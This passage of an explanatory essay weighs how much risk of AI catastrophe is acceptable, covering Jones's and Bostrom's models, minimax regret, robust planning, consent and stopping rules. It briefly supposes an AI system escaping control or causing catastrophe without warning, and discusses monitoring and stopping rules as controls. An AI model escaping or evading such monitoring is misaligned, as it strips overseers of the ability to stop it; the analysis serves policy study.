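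In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight makes people more cautious if AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives. When γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the limit from 30 to 91 per cent. The limit rises because lower death rates make the population grow faster, so after discounting, the future with AI contains about eleven times as much life as the future without it.

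Jones gets this result by comparing AI now with no AI ever. Suppose humanity will last for a thousand generations and AI would double the length of every life. If the alternative were never having AI, a 50 per cent risk of extinction would be worth taking. But if waiting two generations would make AI completely safe, only those two would miss out on longer lives, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Someone who cares about the distant future therefore has good reason to accept a large risk only if waiting wouldn't make AI safer.

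### Choosing without agreed probabilities

All these calculations require probabilities that people who disagree about AI can't agree on. They can still prefer choices that are easy to reverse. Economists use "option value" to mean the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the earlier example of the valley and the dam, waiting a year for the botanists was worth £3.5 million more than building at once.

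Caution doesn't always keep options open. Bostrom fears that a temporary pause could become permanent, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another delay. A country that wanted to keep its options open would therefore need a way to end a pause as well as begin one.

Another method is the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any policy could have achieved in that future. Someone who follows the rule chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

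The next table uses invented values, with regret in brackets. "Going ahead with brakes" means developing AI with monitoring and a tested ability to stop.

| | AI is easy to control | AI is dangerous, with warnings | AI is dangerous, without warnings | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 100 (0) | 20 (60) | 10 (45) | 60 |
| Going ahead with brakes | 95 (5) | 80 (0) | 20 (35) | 35 |
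| Long halt | 50 (50) | 60 (20) | 55 (0) | 50 |

Minimax regret favours going ahead with brakes. A more pessimistic rule, choosing the policy with the best worst case, favours the halt, which never does worse than 50. The strictest precautionary arguments resemble this second rule.

Neither rule uses probabilities, so a far-fetched future counts as much as a likely one once it is on the list. The answers also depend on the values in the table. If a long halt were worth more than 70 in the third future, its largest regret would be the smallest of any option. People who disagree about AI could easily disagree about that value too.

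A person can still use probabilities to work out what she would have to believe to justify a given choice. If she thinks the two dangerous futures are equally likely, then on these values she should go ahead without brakes only if she is more than 87.5 per cent sure that AI is easy to control. If she instead gives the future without warnings a 60 per cent chance and the other two 20 per cent each, she should choose the halt.

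### Policies for many futures

A real decision requires considering far more than three futures. Lempert and colleagues' method for long-term planning uses computers to create hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a guess about how the world works with a policy people might adopt. Planners propose a policy, the computer searches for futures in which it does badly, and the planners revise the policy and try again. Lempert and colleagues call a policy robust if it does reasonably well in most futures and by the standards of people with different values.

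Lempert and colleagues applied this to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. In their analysis, no fixed policy was robust, whether it continued current efforts or sharply increased them. Policies that could change as people learned more did better. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy that requires emissions cuts but has a "safety valve" to keep them from becoming too expensive. A limit on AI could similarly loosen when developers passed agreed safety tests and tighten after a serious accident.

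The method works only if one of the scenarios is close enough to what happens, and the planner of 1951 would probably have left out social media. But she might have noticed that policies did better when the people running them could change course, which she could have learned without imagining the right invention.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), applies similar ideas to AI. Language models wrote most of the first draft under the researchers' direction. The report advises governments to use forecasts as military planners use scenarios. A defence ministry that thinks an invasion is unlikely still prepares for it because it would be disastrous, and doesn't wait for experts to agree on the odds.

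Some preparations are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues give as examples technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and ways to track their progress. Other policies make sense only on one timetable. For example, a government that waits for people to lose their jobs before helping them assumes the losses will come slowly. Even then, retraining or better unemployment insurance may take years to set up, so the government has to start early.

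Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument that preparing too much is always safer than preparing too little could justify almost any amount of precaution. Bad rules can protect large companies from small ones and block research, so that nobody ever sees its benefits. Preparing too little is also risky, because some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years, and many of the recommended preparations would take longer.

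### Who may accept the risk for others

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the fact that a patient decides about her own operation, while anyone who launches a superintelligence decides for everybody, including people who would refuse.

People also have different interests in the decision, so no single level of risk suits everyone. With a 3 per cent discount rate, Bostrom's model implies that a person with six years left to live should accept a risk of up to 84 per cent, while a child with seventy years left should accept no more than 31 per cent. Jones finds that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption would improve their lives more.

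But age and wealth don't determine what people want. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, says he abhors the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's paper and in a recent one by Amodei. He fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's model doesn't show that older people would agree to an early launch.

The people making the decision may also be unusually willing to gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more. A selfish developer gains a chance of a much longer life and ignores everyone who might live after him. If safety research made AI a little less dangerous, such a developer might launch sooner, which would undo some of the benefit.

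Governments allow businesses to expose people to risks they haven't individually accepted, but usually set limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industry shouldn't expose any member of the public to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death a year. A 1 per cent yearly risk of death from AI would be a hundred times that limit. The benefits of AI might be much greater than those of a chemical works, but the comparison shows how unusual it would be to let a company decide for itself whether to impose such a risk.

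Getting everyone's consent would be impossible, and requiring it would rule out a halt to AI development as well, since a person dying of cancer might refuse to wait for a cure. Some people will therefore face a risk they didn't choose. Democracies normally deal with this through public debate and elections, and the losing side can campaign to reverse the decision, but nobody can reverse a decision that kills everyone. One country's voters also can't consent for the rest of the world, and nobody can ask people who haven't been born.

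A decision would be easier to defend if those making it published their estimate of the risk, let independent experts challenge it, and answered to the people they were putting in danger. Future people can't take part in the decision, but those alive today can try to keep choices open for them.

### Hope with a way to stop

Hope is reasonable when people also prepare for disappointment. Climbers on Everest hope to reach the summit, but careful ones also watch the weather, carry spare oxygen and agree on a time to turn back. In May 1996, several climbers kept going after 2 p.m., a common turnaround time, and eight people died when a storm hit. A stopping rule has to work even when success seems close, because that is when people most want to ignore it.

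*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes stopping rules for governments that use AI, which would automatically trigger stricter controls, independent review or suspension if certain abilities or accidents appeared. Officials would also review their arrangements every three or six months. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal. Sarma and colleagues are more doubtful about automatic rules, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable and governments changed little in response. They think it is hard to know in advance which milestone will matter or what to do when AI reaches it.

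American stock exchanges usually stop trading for fifteen minutes if the main share index falls by 7 per cent in a day. This is a useful compromise because it gives investors time to think but leaves them to decide what to do next. Similarly, a rule could require an AI company to stop training after a serious escape, with an outside body deciding when it could resume. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans if AI automates more than half of AI research, and a rule could at least require governments to meet when that happens.

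Safety tests can guide these decisions but can't replace judgement. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe still passes a single test 80 per cent of the time. Developers should therefore decide beforehand how many tests a system must pass and what they will do if it fails one. Bostrom also stresses that tests are worth little if the people in charge won't act on the results.

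In the earlier invented example, going ahead with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was worth 90. Suppose monitoring lowers the value of a good future from 100 to 99, and that stopping a catastrophe in time leaves a future worth 70. Monitoring is then worthwhile if it prevents more than about 13 per cent of catastrophes. If monitors notice 80 per cent of catastrophes, leaders act on half of the warnings, and half of those actions succeed, monitoring prevents 20 per cent and is worthwhile. If leaders act on only a quarter of the warnings, it prevents 10 per cent, which is too few to make up for the value lost by monitoring.

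People also need to be able to recover after they stop using an AI system. A hospital that switches off a faulty system needs staff who can still treat patients without it, and a power company needs engineers who can run the grid by hand. Maintaining these skills costs money and seems wasteful while the AI works well. The skills are no help against a catastrophe that comes without warning and leaves no survivors. If a system could cause such a catastrophe, building it is defensible only if developers first have good evidence that the risk is low enough to accept.
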